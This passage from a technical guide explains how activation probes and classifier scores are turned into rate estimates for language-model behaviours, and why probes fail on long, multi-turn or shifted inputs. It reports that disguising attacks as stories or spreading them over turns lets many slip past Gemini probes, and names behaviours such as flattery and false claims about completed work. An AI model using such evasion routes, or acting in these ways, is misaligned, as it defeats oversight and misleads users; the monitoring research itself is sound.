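The formula also divides any such error by TPR − FPR, so the correction becomes unstable when the two rates are close. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this difference for Mistral Large as a grader of biology answers from two models. The difference was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's, with an interval that included zero. Reusing the error rates from Qwen's answers for Gemma's would have given the wrong correction, even though the grader and the subject were the same. In the paper's simulations of comparisons between two models, using one model's error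 rates for both could give a worse estimate of the difference between the models than no correction at all. These results concern language models as graders, but the same formula applies to a probe.

Median Sweep computes the corrected rate at many thresholds and takes the median, which reduces the influence of a badly chosen threshold. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) describes Median Sweep as the best of the corrected-count methods it reviews. The median presumably doesn't help if the error rates in the new population shift in the same direction at most thresholds. *Quantification under prior probability shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) uses a weaker, testable version of the assumption and shows how to add labels from the target population where some exist.

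The correction can work well when the assumption is close to true. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) used a version of it to count plankton in images from 2014, with error rates measured on 421,238 labelled images from 2013. The main difference between the years was how common plankton were. The interval from the corrected count contained the true number, while the uncorrected count missed it.

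### Averaging calibrated probabilities

A threshold treats a score of 0.51 like a score of 0.99. The third method keeps the difference by averaging the probe's estimates over all N prompts:

R̂ = (1/N) Σ p̂(xᵢ)

Turning probe scores into a rate requires calibrated scores, meaning that among prompts with a score of 0.3, 30% of answers should show the behaviour. Evaluators cannot check this on the training prompts, because logistic regression sets the constant b so that the average prediction on those prompts equals the average label, however poor the probe is. They therefore calibrate on held-out prompts. They can sort these into buckets by score and replace each score with the observed rate in its bucket, or use isotonic regression, which fits a curve of rate against score that never decreases as the score rises.

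To use the calibration elsewhere, an evaluator has to assume that prompts with the same score have the same behaviour rate in both populations. This is covariate shift, with the score as the only measured feature, and it generally conflicts with the assumption behind the corrected count. Take the probe from the first example and calibrate it on a population with a behaviour rate of 20%. There, 80% of the flagged prompts lead to the behaviour, and so do 5% of the unflagged ones. In a new population, the probe flags 6.5%. If the calibration still holds, the rate is

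0.065 × 0.80 + 0.935 × 0.05 = 0.099

or 9.9%. If the TPR and FPR are what stayed the same, the rate is 2%. The share of flagged prompts is 6.5% either way, so it cannot show which estimate is right. A few labels from the new population can: among 200 graded answers, one would expect about 20 cases if the first estimate is right and about 4 if the second is.

The direction of cause and effect helps in choosing a method. A disease causes the test result, so sick people may well test positive at the same rate in regions with more disease as in regions with less. With a language model, the prompt causes the answer, and new users change only the mix of prompts, which seems to favour averaging probabilities. But a probe score compresses thousands of activation values into one number, so prompts with equal scores can carry different risks in two groups of users. This problem also affects reweighting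 by user group.

### Prediction-powered inference

The fourth method requires some labels from the target population, and those labels would give an estimate even without a probe. For n prompts with one graded answer each, the standard error of the observed rate is √(R(1 − R)/n). With 1,000 prompts and a rate of 2%, this is 0.44 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%. The formula treats the prompts as independent draws. If 200 users sent five prompts each, and outcomes for the same user had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be 0.52 percentage points.

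Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the labels with the probe's predictions on a much larger set of N unlabelled prompts:

R̂ = (1/N) Σ p̂(x̃ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − p̂(xⱼ))

The first term is the mean prediction on the unlabelled prompts, and the second is the mean error on the labelled ones. If the probe's predictions are three points too high on average, the second term subtracts those three points. The estimate is therefore unbiased even when the probe is poor. Survey statisticians know the formula as the difference estimator. Its standard error is

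√( Var(y − p̂)/n + Var(p̂)/N )

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled prompts, a behaviour rate of 2%, and calibrated predictions that remove half of the variance. A single label has a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, so the predictions and their errors each have a variance of 0.0098. The standard error is √(0.0098/1,000 + 0.0098/100,000), or about 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for the labels alone. The 95% interval narrows to between 1.4% and 2.6%. Doubling the number of labels and not using the predictions would give about the same standard error. Almost all of the remaining error comes from the labelled sample, so using only 10,000 unlabelled prompts would raise the standard error just to 0.33 percentage points.

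Removing half of the variance is hard at such a low rate. The probe's predictions would have to average about 0.51 for prompts whose answers show the behaviour and 0.01 for the rest. The randomness of sampled answers also limits how much variance any probe can remove.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) reduces the number of labels needed, but it can take more computation than sampling and grading more answers. If prompts and answers have about 500 tokens each, recording activations for 100,000 prompts means processing 50 million tokens. Sampling 1,000 more answers means processing about 1 million, and an automated grader would add perhaps 1 to 2 million. The difference in hardware time would be smaller than the difference in tokens, because generating a token takes longer than reading one, and it would be smaller still with 10,000 unlabelled prompts. PPI makes most sense when people grade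 the answers or when a developer can record activations while the model serves its users.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested PPI on problems from several sciences. Averaging the predictions without a correction gave an interval that missed the true value in every application. Showing that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 labelled images with PPI and 449 with labels alone. The gain was much smaller in a study of income and health insurance, which took 5,569 labelled examples with PPI and 6,653 with labels alone.

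When the probe predicts poorly, plain PPI can be less precise than an estimate that ignores the probe. The table gives standard errors in percentage points, calculated with formulas from Chen and colleagues. The calculation uses the flags from the first example's probe as predictions, with 1,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled prompts from the target population.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
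|---|---|---|
| Counting flags | 6.5% | 0.08 |
| Corrected count | 2% | 0.95 |
| PPI | 2% | 0.72 |
| Labels alone | 2% | 0.44 |
| PPI with a tuned weight | 2% | 0.40 |

The plain count has by far the smallest standard error, but it is the only estimate that is wrong on average, so a narrow interval around it would be badly misleading. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) proposed the remedy in the last row, a tuned weight λ that multiplies the predictions in both terms of the formula. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and λ = 0 uses the labels alone. The best value here is about 0.24. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026), but in practice evaluators estimate λ from the labels, which adds a small error.

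Chen and colleagues prove that the corrected count has a larger variance than PPI in large samples when both use the same labels. However, the corrected count can reuse old labels. If an earlier study had measured the TPR and FPR almost exactly, the corrected count's standard error in the example would fall to about 0.10, but an unnoticed change of one percentage point in the FPR would shift the estimate by 1.3 points. Fresh labels also remove most of the difference between tuned PPI and averaging calibrated probabilities. In this example, calibrating the flags on the 1,000 labelled prompts and averaging the resulting probabilities would give the same standard error as tuned PPI, 0.40.

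PPI's guarantee has two main conditions. First, the labelled prompts must be a random sample from the target population, so prompts that users reported or that an evaluator found interesting do not qualify. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* found that, with random labelling, PPI intervals on real data from automated judges covered the human result about as often as they should, or more often. Second, the labelled prompts must have played no part in training the probe. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) introduced cross-prediction, which lets an evaluator with few labels avoid setting some aside. The method trains several predictors, each without one part of the labels, and measures each one's error on the part left out. The paper found that this gave consistently more statistical power than splitting the labels once.

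### Two systems in daily use

Two companies have published results from production systems that estimate rates from classifier scores. One system scores the content that users see on Pinterest, and the other scores text records. Neither reads a language model's activations, so their results cover only the step from scores to a rate, and any lesson for probes is an inference.

Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, describe Pinterest's system. It estimates what share of the content shown to users belongs to a category such as AI-generated images, separately for each arm of about 100 experiments a day. A language model labels a sample of content from the whole platform. The system divides the classifier's scores into buckets and calculates the rate r_b in each bucket b from these labels. For any group of users, the estimate is then

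R̂ = Σ c_b r_b

where c_b is the share of the content shown to that group whose score falls in bucket b. The bucket rates come from the whole platform, so a new group requires no new labels. The variance is approximately Σ c_b² Var(r_b), which covers uncertainty in the bucket rates but not the possibility that they differ between groups.

About 80% of the content falls in the lowest bucket. In a sample of 10,000 items drawn by views alone, each bucket above a score of 0.3 would contain fewer than 200. Pinterest therefore samples high-scoring items more often and corrects for this when it calculates the rates. An evaluator choosing which answers to grade could do the same with probe scores.

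In about 300 comparisons, the system's 95% interval contained the rate from direct labelling 92% of the time. Direct labelling also has sampling error, so even a perfect system would fall somewhat short of 95%. One experiment used the system's own scores to filter out high-scoring content in two categories. The reductions were 19.4% and 23.5% by direct labelling, but 27.0% and 36.0% by the system's estimates. Xu and colleagues write that all the system's estimates lay within the intervals from direct labelling, but one estimate, 0.87%, was below its interval of 0.91% to 1.11%. If similar content with lower scores replaced the removed content, the old rate for each score bucket would be too low for the filtered group. A developer who blocks prompts with a probe and then measures the remaining rate with the same probe could have this problem too.

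The difference between two groups' rates may be easier to estimate than the rates themselves, because both groups share the calibration error. In an experiment with a small expected effect, direct labelling found rates of 3.83% and 3.67%, a difference that could easily be chance. The system estimated a relative reduction of 4.2%, and its daily estimates of the difference were consistently below zero. Xu and colleagues report this result as highly significant, but their test treats each day as an observation, and an error that biased the comparison in the same way every day would look just as significant.

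One set of bucket rates worked well across countries but can fail across subjects. In the paper's example, AI-generated images may be more common among art than among home decor at the same score. Similarly, the same probe score could correspond to different rates of a behaviour in medical and programming conversations.

Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of error in detail in *SignalCount*. Their company, OuterSignal, built a system that estimates how many records meet a criterion that a user writes in plain language. The system scores a random sample of up to 1,000 records with a classifier, converts the scores to probabilities by isotonic regression, and multiplies the average probability by the total number of records. They compared the estimates with the verdicts of a language model that judges records in the production system, but did not check those verdicts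 against human labels.

Over 1.66 million pairs of scores and verdicts, the probabilities from the first version of the calibration added up to 1.01 times the number of accepted records. But they added up to 2.26 times the true count for criteria that fewer than 1% of records met, and 0.90 times the true count for criteria that more than 20% met. These errors cancel in the total because overestimating a criterion with 5 matches by 6 offsets underestimating one with 300 matches by 6. The calibration was fitted to a mixture of common and uncommon criteria, so it pulled every estimate towards the average rate. If a developer calibrates a probe on all traffic, the same effect could overstate the rate for customers who rarely see the behaviour.

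The standard remedy assumes prior probability shift. It guesses a new rate, rescales every probability to match, averages the results to get a better guess, and repeats this until the rate stops changing. On SignalCount's data, this brought the estimated total to 0.96 times the true total, but raised the median error of individual estimates from 28.7% to 66.7%. For the criteria with the lowest estimated rates, the ratio of estimated to true counts fell from 1.09 to 0.05. The method requires the scores of matching records to have the same distribution for every criterion, and SignalCount suggests that they may not. In a smaller test, the corrected count also underestimated low rates, giving zero for every criterion with a true rate below 1%. For criteria with true rates above 5%, its aggregate estimate was within 8% of the truth.

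A larger sample would not have fixed the bias. The median error was 29.5% with 500 scored records and 29.3% with 1,000. The system therefore widens its intervals by margins fitted to its errors on past criteria. With these margins, the nominal 90% intervals covered the true count 92% of the time for customers whose data was not used in the fitting. An earlier version with a single symmetric margin reached 85.5% coverage. Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues name PPI with a few fresh verdicts as a next step, since it would not require assuming that an old calibration still holds. Each verdict takes seconds, which is a problem for users who expect an estimate while they type, but a developer preparing a forecast before a release has more time.

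## Whether a probe still works on unfamiliar inputs

A probe's error rates and calibration come from labelled data, and a forecast for users outside that data assumes that both still hold. Both can change even when the model does not. New users may write longer prompts, ask about different topics or talk to the model for twenty turns instead of one, and the probe then has to score activations unlike any in its training data. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

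### What can go wrong

A probe may have learned a feature that merely accompanied the behaviour in the measurement set. Suppose half the prompts in that set concern medicine, and the model refuses 90% of those and 10% of the rest. A probe that detects only medical vocabulary has an AUROC of 0.90. Among the medical prompts alone, its AUROC is 0.50 because it gives them all the same score. Its AUROC would also be 0.50 in a population where the model refuses medical and other prompts equally often. Medical vocabulary is then a spurious feature, and an evaluator can find it in the original data by testing the probe on prompts that share a topic and a format.

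A probe can pass that test and still fail later because the model represents the behaviour differently in a new context. The activations still contain the information, but in a direction that no longer matches the probe's weights. The probe's AUROC then falls towards 0.5, or below it if the direction has reversed, while a new probe trained on labels from the new context does well.

The ranking can also stay the same while all the scores move up or down together, a problem known as threshold drift. For example, suppose a probe gives 900 prompts a score of 0.01 and another 100 a score of 0.5, for an average of 5.9%. If the weighted sum that enters the sigmoid is lower by 1 for every prompt in a new context, the scores become 0.004 and 0.27, and the average drops to 3.0%. A threshold of 0.4, which used to flag a tenth of the prompts, now flags none, but the AUROC is unchanged. Without graded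 answers nobody could detect the error, since a lower average score could also mean that the behaviour had become rarer.

| What happened | AUROC within one topic of the old data | AUROC on the new data | AUROC of a probe retrained on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe learned a topic or format | Low | Low | Higher, if the activations hold a better signal |
| The representation changed | High | Low, sometimes below 0.5 | High |
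| The scores shifted together | High | High | High |

A probe's AUROC can fall on a new population even if the probe still works, because the population may contain few easy cases. In that case, even a probe trained on the new population will have a lower AUROC, so the fair comparison is with that retrained probe.

### From synthetic conversations to existing ones

Examples of the behaviour are often scarce, so researchers ask a language model to write them. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, using about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o. When they asked only for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, the texts relied too heavily on particular words. So they had GPT-4o invent pairs of situations, such as a chemical plant's illegal dumping and a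 school's composting project, and write a message for each in a prescribed tone, length, style and language. They also removed ambiguous texts and those with the most telltale words. A classifier that saw only words reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, so a probe could in principle have learned little more than vocabulary.

McKenzie and colleagues applied probes trained entirely on synthetic text to six other collections: harmful requests to a chatbot, medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and synthetic conversations about the use of software tools. For Llama 3.3 70B, the mean AUROC was 0.916, far above that of a classifier based on word statistics. This is good evidence that such a probe can rank real text.

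But the average does not show that the probes failed on the mental health posts, where they did worse than almost all of the language models used for comparison. McKenzie and colleagues do not know why. They also found signs that the probes relied on spurious features. The probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, then as low-stakes once they deleted the word "emergency". GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the AUROC partly measures agreement with GPT-4o. Human reviewers agreed with its labels 87% of the time, somewhat more often than they agreed with each other.

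Stakes may also be an unusually easy concept to transfer. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared stakes with two other concepts: whether a reply could lead to someone's injury, and whether a reply does what the user asked. The data for each concept covered four to six kinds of conversation. For harmful replies, most of the test data paired the same prompt with a harmful and a harmless reply, so a probe that recognised only the topic would score at chance. The table gives the typical AUROC for Gemma 3 27B probes trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the others.

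| Concept | Synthetic conversations | Conversations from existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Probes trained on the test collections themselves reached an AUROC of about 0.98 for all three concepts, so the activations do contain the information despite the low figures. The other probes lacked examples of the right kind. A reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing without reason, by contradicting a document that the user supplied or by embellishing a text, and learning to detect one of these failures helps little in detecting the others. Few examples are needed once somebody knows which kinds to include. About 11 synthetic examples of a given kind gave half of the possible improvement for instruction-following, and about 7 did so for the other two concepts. By contrast,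 when the model that wrote the training data had only a general description of instruction-following, 590 examples produced an average AUROC of just 0.71.

Many behaviours that developers want to forecast, such as flattery or false claims about completed work, probably resemble instruction-following more than stakes, because they too take many forms. Consistent with this, Checkervarty cites a study by Kirch and colleagues (2026) which found that the method of generating training data mattered most for behaviours defined by the intent of a response rather than its surface form.

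For a forecast, the most important transfer is from instructed to unprompted misbehaviour, and none of the studies above tested it. Researchers often get examples of misbehaviour by instructing a model to misbehave, but a deployed model does so without being told to. A probe trained on instructed examples could simply detect the instruction. Testing for this would require natural examples of misbehaviour, whereas the studies above measured properties of texts.

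### Long prompts and several turns

A probe can fail simply because an input is much longer than those it was trained on. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training data included short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but no long prompts. To make long test prompts, they added code from public repositories to attack requests and to harmless coding requests. The resulting harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows, in percent, how often several probes missed an attack or raised a false alarm.

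| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 1.1 | 82.1 |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

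The linear probe here averages its score over every token, so a 50-token request hardly affects the result in a 900,000-token prompt. An attention probe uses a weighted average and learns to give the most informative tokens more weight. That helps with short prompts, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens the many small weights can still add up to more than the few large ones.

MultiMax, one of the new designs, avoids dilution by taking maximums. It has several scoring rules, called heads, and adds up the highest token score under each. But a longer prompt contains more tokens that could score highly by accident. If one harmless token in a million exceeded the threshold, independently of the rest, the probe would raise a false alarm on 1% of prompts with 10,000 tokens and on 59% of those with 900,000. Real token scores are not independent, but the measured jump from 1.1% to 82.1% follows the same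 pattern.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. Distant text therefore cannot dilute an attack, and a single odd token is less likely to trigger an alarm. The probe missed 3.0% of long attacks, although its training included no long prompts. An ordinary attention probe did slightly better after training on long prompts, but that training cost 22 times as much. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs automatically, also produced a design that worked on long prompts. It missed 4.8% of attacks and had a false-alarm rate of 1.7%.

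At least part of the drop in performance looks like threshold drift. The ordinary attention probe missed most long attacks but raised no false alarms on long prompts, so a lower threshold might have caught more attacks with few added false alarms. The MultiMax probe had the opposite pattern, so a higher threshold might have helped. These error rates were measured at only one threshold per probe, so they don't show how well each probe still ranked the long prompts.

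The selected probe still missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, three times its rate for short ones, even though the training data contained multi-turn conversations. In these attacks the user starts with innocent questions and gradually becomes malicious, so part of the difficulty lies in the task itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5% of the same attacks, but it raised more false alarms than the probe on harmless conversations about security (19.7% against 11.5%). When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised short attacks as parts of a story, the probe missed 42.5% of them.

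Even the successful design can bias estimates of how common attacks are, because its false alarm rate rose from 0.7% on short harmless prompts to 1.2% on long ones. If attacks were rare, misuse would appear about half a percentage point higher in an uncorrected count for users who paste in whole codebases, even if they were no more malicious than other users.

### When the representation changes

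Context can also change what a direction in activation space represents. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions and supplied both possible answers in turn. They then fitted a logistic regression to separate factual answers from non-factual ones, using the activations at the word "yes" or "no". After the user announced "opposite day" and a few wrong answers followed, the regression scored non-factual answers higher than factual ones.

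A simple explanation for that result is that the regression may have learned which answer the model was expected to give, rather than which was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data and fitted a new direction that separated the answers correctly in both situations. Then they replayed two longer conversations, one about the model's own consciousness and one in which it talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Answers to general science questions kept roughly the same scores. On questions related to the conversation, answers that the researchers counted as false came to score above those they counted as true.

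The model's answers also changed. Its accuracy on the questions about consciousness fell from 86% to 36% during the first conversation, and on the questions about chakras from 78% to zero during the second, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The direction may therefore still have tracked what the model would assert. This is a problem for a lie detector, but less of one for a forecast of what the model will say, provided that the probe was trained on labels for what the model says. A developer who instead used low "factuality" scores to count false claims would find the fewest in the conversations where the model had become most likely to make them.

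Other experiments by Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the change comes from the role the model plays. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the scores switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. The scores moved much less after a science-fiction story that also contained strange claims but presented them as fiction. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion version, so a test on a small model could miss it. The study used only a handful of conversations, and its activations came from after the answer had begun, whereas a forecast would use activations from before the answer.

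Changing the type of question can have a similar effect, even without a conversation. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a direction on trivia questions to predict, from a question's activations, whether the model would answer correctly, then tested it on five other sets of questions. Across the six models, the AUROC was 0.68 to 0.83 for the birth years of notable people, 0.59 to 0.77 for Olympic gold medals and 0.78 to 0.86 for sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?". The direction also transferred well to questions about cities, but it was close to useless for school mathematics problems. Arithmetic alone does not explain that failure, since the direction worked well on the sums.

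More training data did not help with the school problems. Probes trained on each set generally did reasonably well on new questions from the same set, so the activations contained a usable signal. But the directions learned from the narrower sets were mostly at right angles to one another, and a direction learned from one set did not always work on the others. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that some of these directions reflect cues specific to a dataset. Different internal representations of correctness could also produce this pattern, and distinguishing these explanations would require comparing similar questions within each set. The direction learned from trivia, which covers many subjects, transferred best overall.

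### Features that the model uses

When prompts change, a probe that reads the values the model uses to compute its answer should keep its accuracy better than one that relies on information the model does not use. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by predicting whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly on five tasks. They then altered the prompts in ten ways that did not change how the correct answer is determined, such as adding typos or rephrasing the question.

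In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two others. Earlier research had proposed which intermediate results the model computes to reach its answer. To locate these results, Huang and colleagues copied part of the activations from one prompt into the processing of another and checked whether the answer changed as it would under the proposed mechanism. They called the parts that passed this test causal variables. They trained the same type of probe on these variables, on the activation at the prompt's last token, and on background information from outside the mechanism.

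Replacing the dollar signs with lira signs lowered the model's accuracy only from 96% to 91%, but the AUROC of the probe at the last token fell from 0.96 to 0.63, and that of the probe on the causal variables fell from 0.96 to 0.69. Across all ten alterations, the average AUROC was 0.78 for the causal variables, 0.71 for the last token and 0.68 for the background information. Many places in the network predicted correctness on the original prompts, but only a few still did on the altered ones, and those tended to be places that influence the answer.

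Probes on causal variables outperformed probes on the last token on the price task, on a task about identifying a person in a sentence, and on a task about retrieving facts. The two kinds of probe performed almost identically on multiple-choice exam questions and on a task about following an instruction, where researchers know only part of the mechanism.

A second method by Huang and colleagues, counterfactual simulation, did better, ranking first among all methods on eight of the ten alterations. It takes the causal variables from the new prompt and inserts them into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the model computed the right intermediate value, its answers should match what that value implies, whatever else the host prompts contain. On the prices in lira, this method had an AUROC of 0.86. However, the model must generate several answers per prompt, which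 removes the computational saving that makes activations attractive for forecasting.

Both methods also need a known mechanism. For comparing two prices, researchers can list the steps that any solution must contain, but nobody has a comparable description of how a model flatters a user or invents a web search. For behaviours like these, researchers should choose the layer and position by their performance on prompts that differ from the training prompts, because success on similar prompts is common and is little help in identifying which features will keep working on unfamiliar ones.

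### A good ranking is not yet a rate

A probe can pass its OOD tests with an AUROC above 0.9 and still give a forecast that is wrong by a large factor. McKenzie and colleagues compared probe scores with the observed labels in each test collection and found that the scores were mostly too low. Averaging the scores would therefore have underestimated the share of high-stakes conversations, even though they ranked the conversations well. The size of the error differed between collections, and the mental health posts were among the worst, so a correction fitted to one collection would not suit the next.

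The AUROC also depends on which cases are in the test. McKenzie and colleagues dropped conversations that GPT-4o rated between 4 and 7 on a ten-point scale of stakes, and balanced the rest so that half were high-stakes. The resulting test measures how well a probe ranks clear cases. Real traffic includes the doubtful ones, so the AUROC there would probably be lower. A balanced test also cannot check a forecast rate, because the researchers set the rate themselves. Huang and colleagues balanced their test sets in the same way.

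For uncommon behaviour, most of the AUROC reflects thresholds that nobody would use. At a 1% false-positive rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe found only 43% of the high-stakes conversations. If 1% of all conversations were high-stakes, about seven in ten flags would be false alarms.

Relying on the AUROC for a new population is also difficult because someone has to grade answers from that population to measure it. If those answers are a random sample, they already give an estimate of the rate, so the AUROC is no longer needed as a reason to trust the probe's forecast.

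### Practical choices

The training data should cover the different forms of the behaviour, and listing those forms is more useful than adding similar examples. Checkervarty's transfer test needs no deployment data. The evaluator labels each training example by form, trains a probe on one form and tests it on the others. If the AUROC stays near 1, adding more forms helps little. If it falls to 0.8, a form missing from the list will probably cause errors after release. The test cannot detect forms that nobody thought of, and in Checkervarty's results, transfer looked easier on synthetic data than it was between conversations from existing datasets.

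Training and test prompts should also resemble deployment prompts in length, number of turns, system prompt and attached material. An evaluator can easily imitate some of this by adding documents to short prompts, as Kramár and colleagues did, or by placing a question at the end of a scripted conversation. Scripted conversations seem adequate because Lampinen and colleagues saw similar changes whether Gemma wrote the conversation itself or only processed another model's text.

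Examples from the deployment are better still. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes noticeably by continuing the training on just 32 labelled examples from the target collection, and the synthetic data still helped when they had 256 such examples. But half of the 32 examples were high-stakes. If only 1% of conversations are high-stakes, finding 16 of them at random means labelling about 1,600 conversations. Using probe scores to choose which conversations to label is quicker, but it tends to overlook the cases that the probe already misses.

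Running several probes of different designs can reveal a problem without any labels. On Kramár and colleagues' long harmless prompts, the attention probe flagged none and the MultiMax probe flagged 82.1%, so anyone running both would have known something was wrong. Agreement between probes is weaker evidence, because the linear and attention probes agreed on most of the long attacks and were both wrong. The choice of design also mattered more than the random starting point used in training. On a weighted measure of error, the best design scored 0.025 and the averaged linear probe 0.064, while picking the best of 100 starting points typically reduced the error by only 0.003.

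A language model can check a prompt when the probe's score is inconclusive. Kramár and colleagues sent the roughly 8% of prompts with intermediate probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error margins were wide. Sending only these prompts saves computation, but it leaves the probe's confident mistakes uncorrected, and a probe can be confidently wrong on the prompts least like its training data.

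A small random sample of graded answers from the new setting is the only one of these measures that directly checks the level of the scores. If the ranking has survived, a single constant c can correct the drift:

p̂′(x) = σ(w·h(x) + b + c)

The evaluator chooses c so that the average corrected score equals the rate observed in the sample. In the earlier example of threshold drift, c = 1 would restore the original scores. Estimating one number takes far fewer labels than training a new probe, which has thousands of weights.

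The same sample gives less information about the ranking. Among 200 answers with a behaviour rate of 5%, only about 10 show the behaviour, and an AUROC of 0.85 would have a standard error of about 0.08. That is precise enough to detect a reversed direction but not a moderate decline in AUROC. If the direction has changed, adjusting c would give the right average for the sample but still score individual prompts wrongly, so the forecast would fail again when the mix of prompts changed. An evaluator who suspects that the direction has changed needs more labels, some to retrain the probe and a separate set to check it.

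## Carrying a forecast to a different user population

Even if a probe scores unfamiliar prompts correctly, it gives a behaviour's rate only for the population whose prompts it scored. Developers often need the rate for other people, such as customers in a new country, staff at a company about to buy access, or users who will join when a free version launches. If nobody has graded the model's answers to those people, the forecast must combine labels from the source population with what the developer knows about the target population. Whether this works depends on how the two populations differ.

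### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x be the measured features of a prompt, such as its topic, the user's group, a probe score or a whole activation. Let y record whether the answer shows the behaviour.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of x changes, but the behaviour rate at each value of x stays the same. For example, a chat service might launch a coding plan and attract more programmers. If a programming question is as likely as before to get an answer with an invented function name, only the mix of prompts has changed.

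Label shift, also called prior probability shift, is the assumption behind the corrected count. Suppose a model helps with fraud only when users send a particular trick prompt, which works every time. If the trick spreads on a forum, fraud will become more common on the service, but the new successful attempts will look like the earlier ones.

Under concept shift, the behaviour rate changes even among prompts with the same x. In the earlier hospital example, the model refuses a smaller share of medical questions from staff than from the public. If the service records only topics, x is the same for medical questions from both groups, although the staff's prompts may mention a ward or a patient's chart.

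If the model, its settings and the grader stay fixed, the complete prompt determines the elicitation probability, so concept shift can arise only from something the measured features leave out. More detailed features leave out less, but they also make it harder to find source prompts that match the target prompts.

### Reweighting the source prompts

Covariate shift has a simple correction. Let r(x) be the behaviour rate among prompts with features x, and let P_S(x) and P_T(x) be the shares of such prompts in the source and the target. The target rate is

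R_T = Σ P_T(x) r(x) = Σ P_S(x) · [P_T(x) / P_S(x)] · r(x)

The second form is an average over the source population in which each prompt counts w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x) times. With n graded source prompts, the estimate is

R̂_T = Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ)

Statisticians call this importance weighting, or poststratification when x is a group such as country or topic. The derivation assumes that r(x) is the same in both populations, so it is valid only under covariate shift.

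Suppose the behaviour is citing a reference that does not exist, and a developer has graded answers to 2,000 source prompts:

| Group | Behaviour rate | Source share | Target share | Weight | Source prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General conversation | 0.5% | 70% | 30% | 0.43 | 1,400 |
| Programming | 2% | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 400 |
| Medicine | 6% | 10% | 40% | 4 | 200 |

The source rate is 0.35 + 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.35%. With the target's shares, it is 0.15 + 0.60 + 2.40 = 3.15%.

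This forecast is less precise than 2,000 prompts would suggest, because it depends heavily on the 200 medical ones. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 2,000² / 4,357 ≈ 918

If outcomes varied equally in every group, the forecast would be about as precise as one from 918 prompts drawn directly from the target. Here it is less precise, because the medical outcomes vary most and have the largest weight. The standard error calculated from the three groups is 0.71 percentage points, about the same as for a random sample of 610 target prompts. A developer who knows the target mix in advance can reduce this error by choosing the measurement set to fit it. With 600, 600 and 800 prompts from the three groups, the standard error would be 0.39 percentage points.

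Before a launch, the target mix is a guess. If medicine turns out to make up 30% of the new traffic and the other groups 35% each, the rate is 2.7%. Because the forecast counts answers rather than users, a group that makes up 10% of users but sends 40% of prompts has a share of 40%.

Every kind of prompt in the target must also occur in the source. If the source had no medical prompts, the medical weight would be 40 divided by 0. Software that drops the group and rescales the other two would report 1.25% without any warning. A safer approach is to report the range of rates that the missing prompts allow. If 5% of target prompts are of a kind missing from the source, and the rest have a rate of 2%, the overall rate could be from 1.9% to 6.9%.

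### Weights from activations

Activations can replace the hand-made groups. The developer trains a classifier to tell source prompts from target prompts by their activations, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier assigns a source prompt a probability q of coming from the target, that prompt's weight is q / (1 − q). A medical prompt in the example would have q = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.8, which gives the same weight of 4 as before. The method requires prompts from the target but no graded answers. Those prompts don't exist before a launch, though the developer can sometimes use public chat logs instead.

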